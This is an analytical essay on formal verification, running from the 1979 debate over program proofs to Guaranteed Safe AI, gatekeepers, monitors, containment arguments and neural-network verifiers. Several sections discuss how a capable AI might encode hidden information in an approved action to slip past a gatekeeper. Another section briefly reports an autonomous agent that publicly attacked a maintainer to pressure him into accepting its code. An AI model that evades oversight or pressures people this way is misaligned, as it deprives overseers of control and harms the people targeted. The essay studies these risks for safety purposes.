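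Looking back in *A Polemical Overreach* (2019), Lipton cared mostly about explanation. He contrasts Hales's result with Maryna Viazovska's proof of the related theorem in eight dimensions. Other mathematicians understood her proof within days, and within a week she and four colleagues had used it to settle the problem in twenty-four dimensions. He values proofs that lead to new work, which a formal check of an old result rarely does. A reader asked him about zero-knowledge proofs, cryptographic tools that convince someone a statement is true while revealing nothing about why. Lipton agreed that these were in a sense the opposite of what he meant by a proof.

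Mathematicians generally want a proof to show them why a theorem is true, so that they can build new theory on it. A user of an encrypted messaging service only needs a sound certificate that her messages are private, even if she can't learn from it why that is true.

Whether a machine-checked proof is sound depends on the program that checks it. Harvey Abramson, one of the readers who wrote in support of the 1979 paper by De Millo and colleagues, asked who would verify the verifier, and who would verify whatever did that. Proof alone can't end this regress. But one checker serves thousands of proofs, so many people have reason to inspect it, attack it and build others to compare it with. It therefore gets the kind of attention that De Millo and colleagues said made theorems trustworthy. Experts have to agree about one program and the logic it applies, which is far less than agreeing about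 every proof it checks.

### From what people want to what gets proved

Another of the 1979 objections has held up much better. People's needs are informal and a program is formal, so somebody has to translate one into the other, and no proof can cover that step. De Millo and colleagues were surprised that anyone disputed this.

Maurer didn't dispute it. He distinguished the question of whether a program meets its specification from the question of whether the specification is what the users wanted. A proof can settle only the first. He expected verified programs to go wrong like workers who slow a factory down by obeying every rule to the letter. A verified payroll program might post someone a cheque for $0.00 because its specification didn't rule that out. He still thought the first question worth answering, since a good specification is useless if the program doesn't meet it.

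The specification can be very large. De Millo and colleagues said that the French national railway's payroll used more than 3,000 rates of pay, including one for going uphill and one for going downhill. Joshua Turner, who worked for an insurance company, pointed out that a description detailed enough for a verifier to use is a kind of program, about as long as the original and just as likely to contain mistakes. A verifier could then show only that two programs agree. That is sometimes worth knowing, because two people who work separately seldom make identical mistakes, but it is worth much less if one has copied the other.

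De Millo and colleagues saw this too, writing that checking a program against its specification has value only if people derive the two independently. In practice, when a program fails, its developers change the program to fit the specification or the specification to fit the program. After enough rounds, the two may agree because of these changes, whatever the users wanted.

Richard Hill, who designed statistical software, thought most of the trouble lay in finding out what to build, and that programmers needed better ways to do this more urgently than they needed proofs. He cited a survey of 69 data-processing organisations, which spent 48% of their staff hours on maintaining and extending software. Only 17% of that time, or about 8% of all hours, went on emergency fixes and routine debugging. Much more went on changes that users had asked for. But these figures measure only the time programmers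 spent on errors, and a bug that takes an afternoon to fix may already have done serious harm to somebody else. Hill said he would rather have a program with two bugs now than a perfect one next year, a preference that is sensible for statistical software but would be a poor rule for pacemakers.

### Programs that won't stay still

A theorem about prime numbers doesn't change once it has been proved, but the specification of a working system may change daily. De Millo and colleagues compared such systems to a story in which a time traveller steps on a butterfly and returns to find the present unrecognizable. Because a one-line change can wreck a program, they saw no reason to think that a proof about one version would hold for the next, or that proofs about the parts of a large system could be combined into a proof about the whole.

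This confuses breaking a program with making its old proof useless. A careless change can break a program, and a verifier is meant to catch that, because no proof of the new version will succeed. But a careful change doesn't necessarily make the old proof useless. Maurer explained that a program with a main part and *n* subroutines, each with a precise statement of what it needs and what it delivers, requires *n* + 1 proofs. Someone who rewrites one subroutine has to redo only that subroutine's proof, as long as its statement stays the same. He admitted that this worked cleanly only for programs whose parts passed information to one another in simple ways. Signal's developers work in much the same way, rechecking their proofs whenever the code changes.

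Finally, De Millo and colleagues feared that engineers who believed a system was provably correct would remove the safeguards they had added when they were less sure. Failures would then be rare but enormous, an outcome they called the Titanic effect. Their example was Euclid, a programming language meant for verification. Its designers had made no special provision for handling run-time errors, because verified programs should not have errors.

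That was a bad decision, and the fear behind the objection is reasonable. But the decision came from overconfidence, which can have many causes. A team proud of its careful habits might drop a safeguard too. A proof has one advantage here, which is that it comes with a list of assumptions, and engineers can ask what would happen if each one failed. Whether they do depends on their project's culture.

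### Is the proof about the machine?

The philosopher James Fetzer thought that De Millo and colleagues had reached the right conclusion for the wrong reasons. In *Program verification*, Fetzer (1988) distinguished algorithms from programs. An algorithm is a logical structure, and people can prove things about it. A program, as he used the word, makes a physical computer do something, and nobody can prove by deduction what a physical object will do. He concluded that a completely reliable method for guaranteeing a program's performance was "not even a theoretical possibility".

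Supporters of verification had invited this objection. C. A. R. Hoare, one of the founders of the field, had written that a programmer could in principle discover all the consequences of running a program by pure deduction from its text. Taken literally, that is false, because a power cut can change what happens when a program runs and can't be deduced from the text.

Many of the letters that followed were furious, and some called the article irresponsible. The logician Jon Barwise reviewed the better ones in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* in 1989. William Bevier, Michael Smith and William Young argued that the gap between a silicon logic gate and the mathematical function it computes is too small to matter, and that denying any useful connection between the two would mean denying that physics is possible. They also said they had always wanted highly accurate predictions,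 not mathematical certainty. Barwise thought they had given up something important too quickly, because by defending verification as a kind of physical science they were backing away from Hoare's original mathematical claim.

Barwise's own solution was to keep the mathematics but remember, once a proof about a program is finished, that it is about a mathematical model of a computer. Its conclusion applies to a real computer to the extent that the model fits, and there is usually no way to prove that it fits. Mathematicians at work easily slip into treating a model and the thing it models as identical, which Barwise called the Fallacy of Identification.

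On this view Fetzer is correct, and verification is no more limited than any other applied mathematics. Nobody can prove that a bridge will stand, only that a structure with certain properties would. Computers match their models unusually well because people designed them to. A model of the people and places around an AI system is likely to fit much less closely.

Fetzer's position was also less extreme than the abstract of his article suggests. Barwise quotes him as allowing that "inconclusive relative verifications" of physical systems were possible. These are verifications that hold given certain assumptions about the world, and a formal guarantee provides little more than that.

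Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, reaches a similar conclusion, though less patiently. Lawrence Paulson created Isabelle, a widely used program for writing and checking formal proofs, so he is hardly neutral. He thinks Fetzer's argument works only against someone who claims that verification makes testing unnecessary. Every model leaves things out, but Newton's laws were still good enough to put people on the Moon.

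Paulson adds that testing alone cannot fill the gap. An experienced driver who takes a car round the block can judge fairly well how it will handle a hill or a wet road, but a tester can't judge software this way. He compares software to a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it. A tester would have to think of trying 26 leaves, whereas a proof covers every number of leaves, if the model includes leaves.

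### A compiler and an operating system

De Millo and colleagues also predicted that it would be basically impossible to verify any system large and flexible enough to do a real-world task, however high the stakes. They gave compilers and operating systems as examples of software whose specifications fill volumes that nobody believes to be complete. Researchers have since verified much of a compiler and the core of an operating system.

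CompCert is a compiler that translates programs written in C into instructions for a processor. Its developers proved that these instructions do what the C program prescribes. A reader of Lipton's essay explained in a comment that the proof covers only roughly the middle third of the process, after the compiler has worked out the structure of the text and before the last conversion into machine code.

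That division made an unusually clean test possible. A tool called Csmith writes random but valid C programs and gives each one to several compilers. All the compiled versions should print the same answer, so if one differs, a compiler has a bug. According to the study, which the same comment quotes, Csmith found bugs in every compiler tested, but CompCert's were in the parts without a proof. The middle section of CompCert had none of the kinds of bug found in the middle sections of all the others. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no wrong output, after about six years of processor time.

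In 1979 De Millo and colleagues complained that there was "absolutely no objective evidence" that verification worked as well as even casual testing. These test results are such evidence, and they came from people who were trying to break compilers. They don't show that CompCert's proof is free of mistakes, since random programs exercise only some of what a compiler can do. But the testers found bugs only in the unproved parts of CompCert, which is hard to explain if the proof was only agreement among experts.

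seL4 is a kernel, the small central part of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart. It has thousands of lines of code, while a complete desktop system has millions. Its developers proved in Isabelle that the C code does what a precise specification requires. In the original proof, they assumed that the hardware and the C compiler worked, and that some low-level code that starts the machine and interacts directly with the processor did too.

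Paulson asked Gerwin Klein, who led the verification, what there was left to test. There turned out to be quite a lot.

| What the developers still test | What the proof leaves open |
|---|---|
| Code inside the kernel that the proof treats as an assumption | Whether that code does what the proof assumes |
| The kernel in configurations that nobody has verified | Whether the results carry over |
| Whether verified functions behave as their designers expected | Whether the specification is the right one |
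| Speed and other matters of timing | Properties that are not in the specification |
| The kernel together with other libraries and frameworks | Whether unverified software around it causes trouble |

This is very different from the Titanic effect, because the people with the best reason to trust the proof have kept testing what it doesn't cover.

Bugs in other verified systems fit the same pattern. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues searched several verified distributed systems, in which computers cooperate over a network, and found a number of bugs, some of them serious. The bugs were in the specifications, the verification tools and especially the places where verified code met unverified code. They did not find mistakes in the protocols that the proofs covered. To a user whose data disappears, the whole system has failed, but knowing where these bugs were helps engineers decide where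 to look for others.

So the prediction was wrong as De Millo and colleagues stated it, but a weaker version has held up well. Both CompCert and seL4 took years of specialist work, and their proofs are several times as long as the code they cover. The computer scientist Harry Lewis, whom Lipton quotes, wrote around 2019 that hardware designers used verification widely but that it was "still a rarity" for large software systems. The successes have also been in software such as compilers, kernels and encryption protocols, where the specification is complicated but changes slowly and thousands of people depend on it. Nobody has a similar reason to write down exactly how one company's expenses system should behave, and the company would change its rules before the specification was finished.

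### When software writes the proof

Cost was always the most practical objection. In 1979 Maurer offered to prove a two-page program for writing cheques for about $10,000 and agreed that this was not worth the money. Artificial intelligence may change how much human labour a proof takes. A language model can now write a proof for a proof assistant such as Lean and, if Lean rejects a step, try again as often as necessary. Nobody has to trust the model, because Lean checks every proof equally strictly, whoever wrote it. Even a thousand failed attempts use only computing time.

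Having machines write and check proofs suits verification better than it suits most of mathematics. De Millo and colleagues found verification proofs dreary, long and shallow, with no ideas in them, and people are glad to hand that kind of work to a machine. Using machines also removes what was left of their argument about readers, because a social process can't be what makes a proof's steps valid if neither its author nor its checker is a person.

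Mathematicians have found that a model's proof can pass every check and still prove something slightly different from what they asked. Software has the same problem. A small example is leftpad, a function that adds characters to the front of a piece of text until it reaches a given length. *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (Computer Things, 2025), whose author runs a project that collects formally verified versions of leftpad, mentions an article arguing that most of them, and perhaps all, have bugs. This could happen even if every proof is valid, because "length" can mean different things. A single emoji or accented letter on the screen may be several units in the computer's memory, so a program that counts the units correctly can still leave a column of text out of line.

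If a function that fits in a few lines can go wrong like this, quicker proofs will not by themselves make larger specifications right, though they may help indirectly. Engineers who have spent months on a proof will be reluctant to change the specification afterwards. If the proof takes an hour, they can try a version of the specification, see what follows from it and correct it. They could also prove several modest properties of a system where they once had to choose one.

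There is also a danger that the 1979 paper described before the technology existed. If one model writes the program, the specification and the proof, and revises all of them until the checker accepts the result, the specification is no longer independent of the program. A misunderstanding of what the user wanted will appear in both, so they will still agree. Someone who knows what the system is for has to read the specification and judge whether it is right, which for the French railway would mean reading more than 3,000 rates of pay.

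## Can guarantees be extended to AI systems that act in the world?

The proofs about CompCert and seL4 cover only what happens inside the computer. That is enough for a compiler, which translates one text into another. But an AI system that runs a power grid or orders chemicals for a laboratory can do harm with output that looks correct on a screen, so a useful guarantee about it has to cover the output's effects in the world.

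*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to provide formal guarantees for AI systems that act in the world. Its seventeen authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in AI, and Steve Omohundro. Muehlhauser had argued against Goertzel using Omohundro's argument that advanced AIs would protect their goals.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

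Guaranteed safe AI has three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines which of these effects are acceptable, in the model's terms. The verifier produces a proof, or some other quantitative assurance, that the system meets the specification in the model.

One example from Dalrymple and colleagues is a machine that makes DNA to order. An AI designs a sequence, and the world model relates the structure of molecules to disease. The specification sets a limit on the risk of harm, and the machine makes the sequence only if the verifier confirms that the risk is below the limit. Nobody has to understand how the AI came up with the sequence. This is the proposal's main attraction, because a description of the world may be much simpler than the AI that acts in it. They point out that the rules of chess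 are simpler than a strategy for playing it well.

They don't think testing can do the same job. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users got round its safety precautions within a day of its release. They also suggest that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, it probably fails less than once in a million miles. This overstates what the test shows, because a car that fails once per million miles on average has about a 37% chance of completing its first million without a failure. It would take roughly three million failure-free miles to be 95% confident that the rate is no higher. The estimate would also go out of date if other drivers became more aggressive around self-driving cars.

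Dalrymple and colleagues grade each of the three parts by how much safety it would give if it worked.

| Part | Bottom of the scale | Around the middle | Top of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (levels 0 to 5) | None, so the assumptions stay hidden in the training data | Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | None needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
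| Safety specification (levels 0 to 7) | None | Hand-written rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to formalise | Everything that people might want, in every context |
| Verifier (levels 0 to 10) | No quantitative guarantee | Automated attacks that also examine the system's internal states | A proved limit on the chance of failure, with a proof short enough for people to check |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" says that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. Its definition of guaranteed safe AI is looser and includes methods that would find the right answer if they ran forever. "Guaranteed" can therefore mean much less than proven, and it matters which level each part has reached. If the world model is only at level 1, a black-box simulator trained on data, even a flawless proof would establish a fact about the simulator and not about the real world.

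### What is a one-in-a-million bound worth?

Suppose a verifier proves that an AI has at most a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm, provided the world model is right. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong in some way that matters. The proof covers nothing in that case, so a cautious user has to assume the worst. The overall chance of harm is then at most

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01000099,

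or about 1%. That is ten thousand times the figure in the proof. A better proof would barely help. If the verifier brought its bound down to one in a billion, the total would still be about 1%, whereas halving the chance of a bad model would halve the total. Harm isn't certain when a model is wrong, of course. If only one wrong model in ten led to harm, the total would be about 0.1%, but that one in ten is another number that the proof doesn't supply.

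Time makes this worse. In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues consider a model that has at most a chance ε of being wrong at each step. If someone proves a policy safe in that model for *n* steps, it will be safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With an error rate of 0.1% per step, the formula guarantees a 99% chance of safety over ten steps but only about 37% over 1,000. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest running an AI for a limited period and shutting it down unless the verifier approves it again. A hundred runs of ten steps still add up to 1,000 steps, so the breaks help only if people use them to compare the model with what happened and correct it.

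The 1% comes from people who have tested the model, argued about it and watched it make predictions. The verifier can't supply it because, as Barwise noted, there is usually no way to prove that a model fits. Most of a user's remaining confidence therefore rests on these people's judgement. The proof still makes that judgement easier, because they have to decide whether a description of a power grid is accurate rather than whether an opaque AI will ever do something terrible to the grid, and grid engineers know how to argue about the accuracy of such descriptions.

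### Is the world too complicated to model?

Andrew Dickson, a critic of the proposal, doubts that anyone could write the description. He says that physics, chemistry and biology are far from having complete sets of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules a prover would need far better data about the starting state of the world than anyone has. He gives the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021, as an example of what verification does achieve. Its engineers had a guarantee that bugs in the design of the onboard software would not make the lander fail, but no guarantee that it would land safely.

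Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the software-testing library Hypothesis and likes formal verification, makes a similar objection in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He said that adding a world model only moves the problem, because someone then has to convince him that the model matches reality closely enough. He would rather they spent the time listing the dangers and working out directly whether each was real.

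Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, accepts that every model is imperfect but says that a model can be imprecise without being wrong (*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*). For example, a model might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, which can be true even if nobody knows the exact temperature or the exact state of the equipment when it was switched on. Ammann calls such a model a sound overapproximation, meaning that it allows for everything that could really happen and perhaps for some things that couldn't. If a system is safe in all of those cases, it is safe in the one that actually occurs.

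This is a good answer to the demand for perfect data, and engineers already use such margins. But a model can be so cautious that it is useless. If it covers everything a pedestrian could physically do, including leaping out from behind any parked van, the verifier will approve only a car that hardly moves. One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* called it "risible" to claim that such sound models could be tight enough to be informative. That criticism seems about right for models of a conversation, but too strong for models of electrical equipment.

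Omohundro has replied to Dickson that physicists have a complete account of the laws that govern everyday life, and that each branch of engineering has reliable models. He may be right about the laws, but nobody can calculate from them what a living cell will do next. The engineering models are more useful, but they exist mainly for things that people designed.

People are the hardest part to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving each person in the model a set of possible behaviours and requiring the AI to be safe whichever they choose. Another commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone could do this for human psychology, since Ammann wants the method to contain AIs that may be able to exploit that psychology. Ammann had already conceded much of the point by recommending the approach for electrical grids, supply chains and research processes, and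 not for chatbots or problems that depend on what particular individuals do.

Dalrymple and colleagues have a more general reply to the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that the AIs people fear most could carry out complicated plans reliably, so if such AIs are possible, accurate world models must be too. This doesn't quite follow. An AI needs only one plan that works to do harm, whereas a verifier has to cover every plan it might try. The AI's own world model might also consist of billions of numbers that no human can audit.

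### Machines that make DNA

The two sides have argued most concretely about DNA synthesis. Max Tegmark and Omohundro proposed in 2023 that synthesis machines should come with proofs of safety. Hatfield-Dodds took this to mean that a machine would have to prove each sequence safe for humans, and said the proposal asked for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Biologists don't know what all the DNA in the human body does.

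Omohundro replied that they had meant something much simpler. A biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the machine would provably refuse to make anything else. Engineers could plausibly prove this because it is a property of software, hardware and a list. But the board's members would still have to judge which sequences are safe, and scientists who want to make something new would have to wait for their decision.

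Hatfield-Dodds was criticising a real proposal. The example in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* calls for a verifier that can take a given sequence and show that its risk of harmful uses is below a limit. Ammann defends a version of this. She says that to guarantee a virus can't infect a person, it would be enough to model each pairing of a protein the virus codes for with a protein on the surface of human cells, and show that none could let the virus in. The calculation would cover a patch of membrane with a radius of about 100 nanometres, rather than a whole body.

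She admits that this rule would also block some useful gene therapies and that the scheme is beyond current abilities. The rule also covers only one kind of harm. A gene for a toxin can be dangerous without any virus entering a human cell, and Dalrymple and colleagues include toxic substances in their specification. Narrowing the property makes a proof more feasible but leaves more harms uncovered.

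### Can a checker contain a general AI?

Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that verified tools can replace generally capable AI. He welcomes AI that writes verified software, but he expects explicit software to keep falling short of machine learning on the tasks machine learning does best. He also doubts that an AI that only answers questions will stay limited to that, because someone will ask it for the best next action, phrase the request so that the answer is a command to a robot, and run the process in a loop.

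Omohundro argues that developers can keep using machine learning, however powerful or opaque the AI, as long as a gatekeeper controls what it does in the world. The AI must supply a proof with each proposed action. The gatekeeper only has to check the proofs, and it blocks any action whose proof fails. This deals with the loop because every command has to pass the gatekeeper, but it doesn't constrain an AI that someone runs without one.

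A clever AI might still hide something harmful in an action that meets the specification. If a thousand circuit designs all meet it, the AI could encode about ten bits of information in its choice of design. Ammann would like a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI could then only give that answer or decline, which would convey at most one bit. Few engineering problems have a single correct answer, so she would also accept a limit on how much information the choice can carry.

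The gatekeeper depends on the world model too, so Ammann adds a monitor that compares the model's predictions with events while the system runs. When they differ, a simpler and more conservative controller takes over. In one design, the verifier looks only a couple of steps ahead, rather than trying to show that the AI will be safe indefinitely. It checks that the simple controller could still bring the system back to safety from there. If not, the simple controller takes over at once.

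The arithmetic above suggests that monitoring is useful even with a guarantee, though the commenter who scoffed at sound models thought it an excellent idea that a real guarantee would make pointless. If a monitor caught nine out of ten dangerous model errors in time, the overall bound of 1% would fall to about 0.1%, which no improvement in the proof could achieve. But the design needs a safe state to return to. A self-driving car can pull over and a grid can fall back on ordinary control software, but nobody can recall a virus once it has been released.

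### Does computability theory rule it out?

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca and colleagues argue on mathematical grounds that no procedure can ensure that a sufficiently capable AI never does anything unsafe. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, sets out the argument and explains its limits.

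The argument starts from the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will eventually stop. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this correctly for every program. Suppose there were a perfect safety checker, which could decide whether any program would ever do something unsafe. For any program *X*, we can write a new program that first runs *X* and then does the unsafe thing. The new program is unsafe exactly when *X* stops. The checker could therefore be used to decide whether any program stops, which is impossible, so no perfect safety checker can exist. Henry Gordon Rice proved a general version of this result in 1953.

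The proof is correct, but it is about arbitrary programs, while engineers care about particular ones. CSER gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops, and anyone can see that it will do so. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem.

A gatekeeper can also avoid the theorem's limit because it is allowed to refuse safe actions. The theorem rules out a checker that always gives the right answer, but a gatekeeper can still approve only actions that come with a valid proof of safety and refuse everything else. It will then refuse some safe actions, including some that nobody could ever prove safe, which makes the system less useful.

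Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this by assuming that a superintelligence might run arbitrary programs as part of its own working, so that checking it would mean checking all of them. CSER replies that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs, and that solving useful problems doesn't require running them. That is possible, but it would be a real restriction. AI agents that write and run code are useful largely because their makers did not fix in advance which programs they may run. An agent behind a gatekeeper would need a proof for each new program before running it. CSER also grants that a program may be predictable in principle but far too complex for anyone to predict in practice.

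### What can verifiers prove about neural networks now?

Researchers can already prove some things about neural networks, the kind of system behind most modern AI. A network is a long calculation that uses numbers, called parameters, adjusted during training. Verifiers usually start by overapproximating the network, much as Ammann proposes to overapproximate the world.

A network with two units shows how splitting a problem into cases can help a verifier prove a bound. Each unit passes positive numbers through unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. One receives the input *x*, the other receives −*x*, and the network adds their outputs. Suppose that *x* lies between −1 and 1, and someone wants to prove that the total never exceeds 1.5. Each unit's output is between 0 and 1, so the verifier's first bound on the total is 2. This is too loose because the two outputs are never both positive.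 The verifier therefore splits the problem at *x* = 0. On each side, one unit gives 0 and the other gives at most 1, so the total is at most 1, which completes the proof.

Splitting takes a lot of computation because each further unit can double the number of cases, so thirty units can give more than a billion. Much of the skill is in finding bounds tight enough to avoid most splits.

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe how seven tools competed on 25 sets of problems. These were some of them:

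| What the network does | Parameters | What the tools had to prove or refute |
|---|---|---|
| Controls a small drone in a simplified model of its flight | 275 | A condition for stable flight holds throughout a chosen region |
| Classifies small images with a vision transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | The answer stays the same when every pixel value changes by up to 1/255 of its range |
| Estimates the remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000 to 262,000 | The estimate stays within limits when sensor readings change |
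| Predicts settings for a power grid | 4,000 to 680,000 | Any breach of the grid's operating limits stays within a tolerance |
| Generates a picture of a vehicle at a requested distance | 500,000 to 68 million | A second network's estimate of the distance stays close to the request |
| Classifies photographs | 138 million | The answer stays the same when small changes affect anything from one pixel to all of them |

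The organisers set these problems, and tools could take part without solving them all. Even so, the largest network was small by current standards. Hatfield-Dodds calls a model with a few billion parameters "very small", and such a model would have at least ten times as many parameters as the photograph classifier. The vision transformers use the same basic design as large language models, but the team that proposed them had cut them down to two or three layers to make verification possible, and these reduced models classified only about 60% of images correctly.

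The properties are also limited, since most concern the network's outputs for a given range of inputs. A proof that tiny changes to a photograph won't alter its label doesn't show that the label is right. The drone problem comes closest to guaranteed safe AI because it includes a model of how the drone moves. But that model is a small neural network trained to approximate the drone's motion in two dimensions, so even a perfect proof wouldn't show how well it matches a real drone.

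Verifiers are software and can make mistakes, which the scoring rules took into account. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer, so one mistake cancelled fifteen successes. Some problems were included only to catch tools that claimed false proofs. Computers also round numbers, and Hatfield-Dodds warns that a proof that ignores the rounding is worthless. At least one tool, PyRAT, accounts for it, which answers that objection for networks of this size.

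*VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) invited teams to the seventh neural network verification competition, in Lisbon in July 2026. But verifying bigger networks is only part of what guaranteed safe AI needs. Omohundro agrees with Hatfield-Dodds that these methods are unlikely to be practical for the largest models, so he wants gatekeepers to check what an AI proposes instead of its inner workings.

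### A change of direction in Britain

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, has been trying to build the tools for this through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple led at first. According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the original plan in early 2024 was to demonstrate that the most advanced AI could bring economic benefits in business- and safety-critical work. Technical Area 1 of the programme was to build the mathematical tools, and Technical Area 2 was to develop the machine learning that would use them. In 2025 ARIA invited bids to lead the second phase of Technical Area 2. DevelopmentAid's tender listing, *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025), gives the budget as £18 million.

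ARIA cancelled that phase shortly before applications closed. In an interview that ARIA (2025) published in November, the programme's leaders said they would more likely than not have selected nobody. They had come to see a dedicated team as much less valuable, because the last four or five leading AI models had improved so quickly that many of the capabilities the team was meant to develop would probably arrive anyway.

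ARIA has since put more of its effort into the mathematical tools. Its *Safeguarded AI* page lists cybersecurity and microelectronics as the likely first uses, and describes the core mission of building a mathematical assurance toolkit for AI as unchanged. Ammann now directs the programme, and Dalrymple has become a technical adviser.

ARIA said it changed targets because AI was improving faster than expected, so the change doesn't show that the original idea failed. But the new targets are the ones the critics would have chosen. A chip or a piece of software is a human design with a fairly precise description, so a world model of it would leave out little. Secure software and hardware would still be very valuable, and Ammann argues that they would make it harder for criminals or rogue AIs to attack power and water supplies. But neither they nor better theorem-proving by commercial AI models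 would show that anyone can write an adequate world model for an AI that deals with people.

### What happens when guaranteed systems meet?

The guarantees discussed so far involve one AI and one world model. In practice, many systems from different makers would act in the same world, and each would be part of the others' surroundings.

A local grid with 40 megawatts to spare might serve 10,000 home batteries, each with a controller proven to charge only when electricity is cheap and never draw more than 5 kilowatts. The makers' world models assume that a battery's charging doesn't affect the price, which is accurate enough for one battery. One night the price drops, all 10,000 start charging together, and they draw 50 megawatts. The grid fails even though every battery has done what its maker proved it would, because the proofs covered each battery separately and not their combined demand.

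Guarantees can sometimes be combined. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend proving a large system part by part, with a contract for each part like the statements that Maurer wanted for subroutines. In the example, the grid operator could cap each battery at 4 kilowatts. Multiplying the cap by 10,000 batteries would then prove that the total could never exceed 40 megawatts. But the proof would hold only if every maker accepted the cap and nobody connected another battery without telling the operator. Engineers who design a whole aircraft can write such contracts for all of its parts, but rival companies that release AI agents onto the internet have no common designer to write them.

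If proofs show that each of 100 systems has at most a one-in-a-million chance of failing in its model, the chance that any of them fails in its model is at most one in 10,000. Errors in the models are the bigger worry. If each maker writes its own model, with an independent 1% chance of a serious error, the chance that at least one of the 100 models has such an error is about 63%. If they all share a model, the chance falls to 1%, but an error would affect all 100 systems. Dalrymple and colleagues expect developers to save money by reusing specifications and verification methods, and Ammann expects them to reuse world models too, so shared errors are a realistic danger.

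When one system relies on another's guarantee, there also has to be a way to check that the guarantee applies to the machine it is dealing with. Dickson asks how anyone could tell that a machine's circuits match the ones in its proof. Ammann would attach the proof to the machine cryptographically and use tamper-resistant hardware. That could show that the other machine is running the version with the proof, but its maker may release a new version next week. The new version can have a valid proof of its own and still behave in ways that other makers' world models left out, so those makers would have to check their own guarantees again.

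## How could a project's culture change what its system does?

Developers' values affect users only when they change something in the system, such as a line of code, a setting or the text an AI learns from. Even the most ambitious guarantees leave many decisions about these things to people. How much a user can rely on a project's culture therefore depends on how well the system reflects those people's values.

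### From a belief to a release

Suppose an engineer at a messaging service proposes that the app upload each user's address book to tell people which of their friends already use it. The encryption proof covers only messages, so if no law forbids the upload, whether it goes ahead depends on the staff.

A project's culture first affects its system through hiring. If the company has hired people who care about privacy, one of them may object to an idea that threatens it while the idea is still a sketch and easy to drop.

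If the idea gets as far as code, a reviewer can reject it. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 30% chance of seeing the problem and objecting. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one objects is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. If they think so alike that they always reach the same judgment, the chance is still 30%. A shared culture can therefore help each reviewer catch the violations they have been taught to look for, while making the group more likely to miss others.

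Reviewers also have to be willing to say no. Anthropic (2026) describes how an autonomous AI agent submitted code to matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts. When a maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind.

Perhaps the reviewers accept the upload as long as users can switch it off. The default setting then matters more than the code. If one user in ten changes the default, the app uploads 90% of address books when the default is "on" and 10% when it is "off".

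Finally, somebody may be able to stop the release. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) borrow a distinction from the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which is the ability to make a decision take effect. A privacy officer with a veto has formal authority, but she has very little real authority if she first hears about the address books on the morning of the launch.

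Developers can also pass their values to an AI model through the text they train it on, the answers they reward and, increasingly, a set of written principles. These methods are less dependable than changing code, because an engineer who deletes an upload feature knows it is gone, while training only makes a behaviour more or less likely.

### Principles for events nobody foresaw

The engineers in this story had no rule about address books. The best theoretical argument for culture is about this situation. The economist David Kreps developed it in *Corporate culture and economic theory* (1990), and Itoh's *A Retrospective* (2016) summarizes it clearly.

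Kreps started from employment. An employer and an employee can't list in advance everything that might happen, so they sign an incomplete contract, one that doesn't settle what to do in every situation. The employer usually decides the rest as events arise. The employee accepts this because the employer has a reputation for fairness and would lose it by abusing that power.

But a reputation works only if people can tell whether the employer behaved fairly, and they have no agreed terms to check when something unforeseen happens. They might blame a fair employer or excuse an unfair one. Kreps thought an organisation could solve this with a principle that everyone applies to new cases in roughly the same way. He defined corporate culture as partly the principle and partly the means of communicating it, so that people lower down can monitor whether their superiors apply it. He expected it to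 be "the product of evolution inside the organization", shaped by the organisation's experiences.

A principle such as "we collect only what we need to deliver a message" would settle whether to upload users' address books, even if its author had never considered the question. "We respect our users" would not settle it, because the engineer who proposed the upload could sincerely say that it helped users.

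This is an advantage over a specification, but the theory has limits. Kreps wrote that economists still lacked a framework for dealing with the unforeseen. His account is also about coordination, and people can coordinate on a bad principle. "Never embarrass a senior manager," for example, is easy to apply to new cases, and everyone can tell when someone has broken it.

### When is a norm worth keeping?

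A simple repeated game shows how strong a reputation has to be to deter a violation. A developer in good standing earns *v* each period because users trust her. She gets one chance to gain *g* by breaking a norm, perhaps by selling the address books. Someone notices the breach with probability *p*, in which case she loses all her standing from the next period onwards. Income next period is worth *d* times as much to her as the same income now.

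Her future standing is worth

*dv* + *d*²*v* + *d*³*v* + … = *dv* / (1 − *d*).

She loses this with probability *p* if she breaks the norm, so she keeps it as long as

*g* ≤ *p* · *d* · *v* / (1 − *d*).

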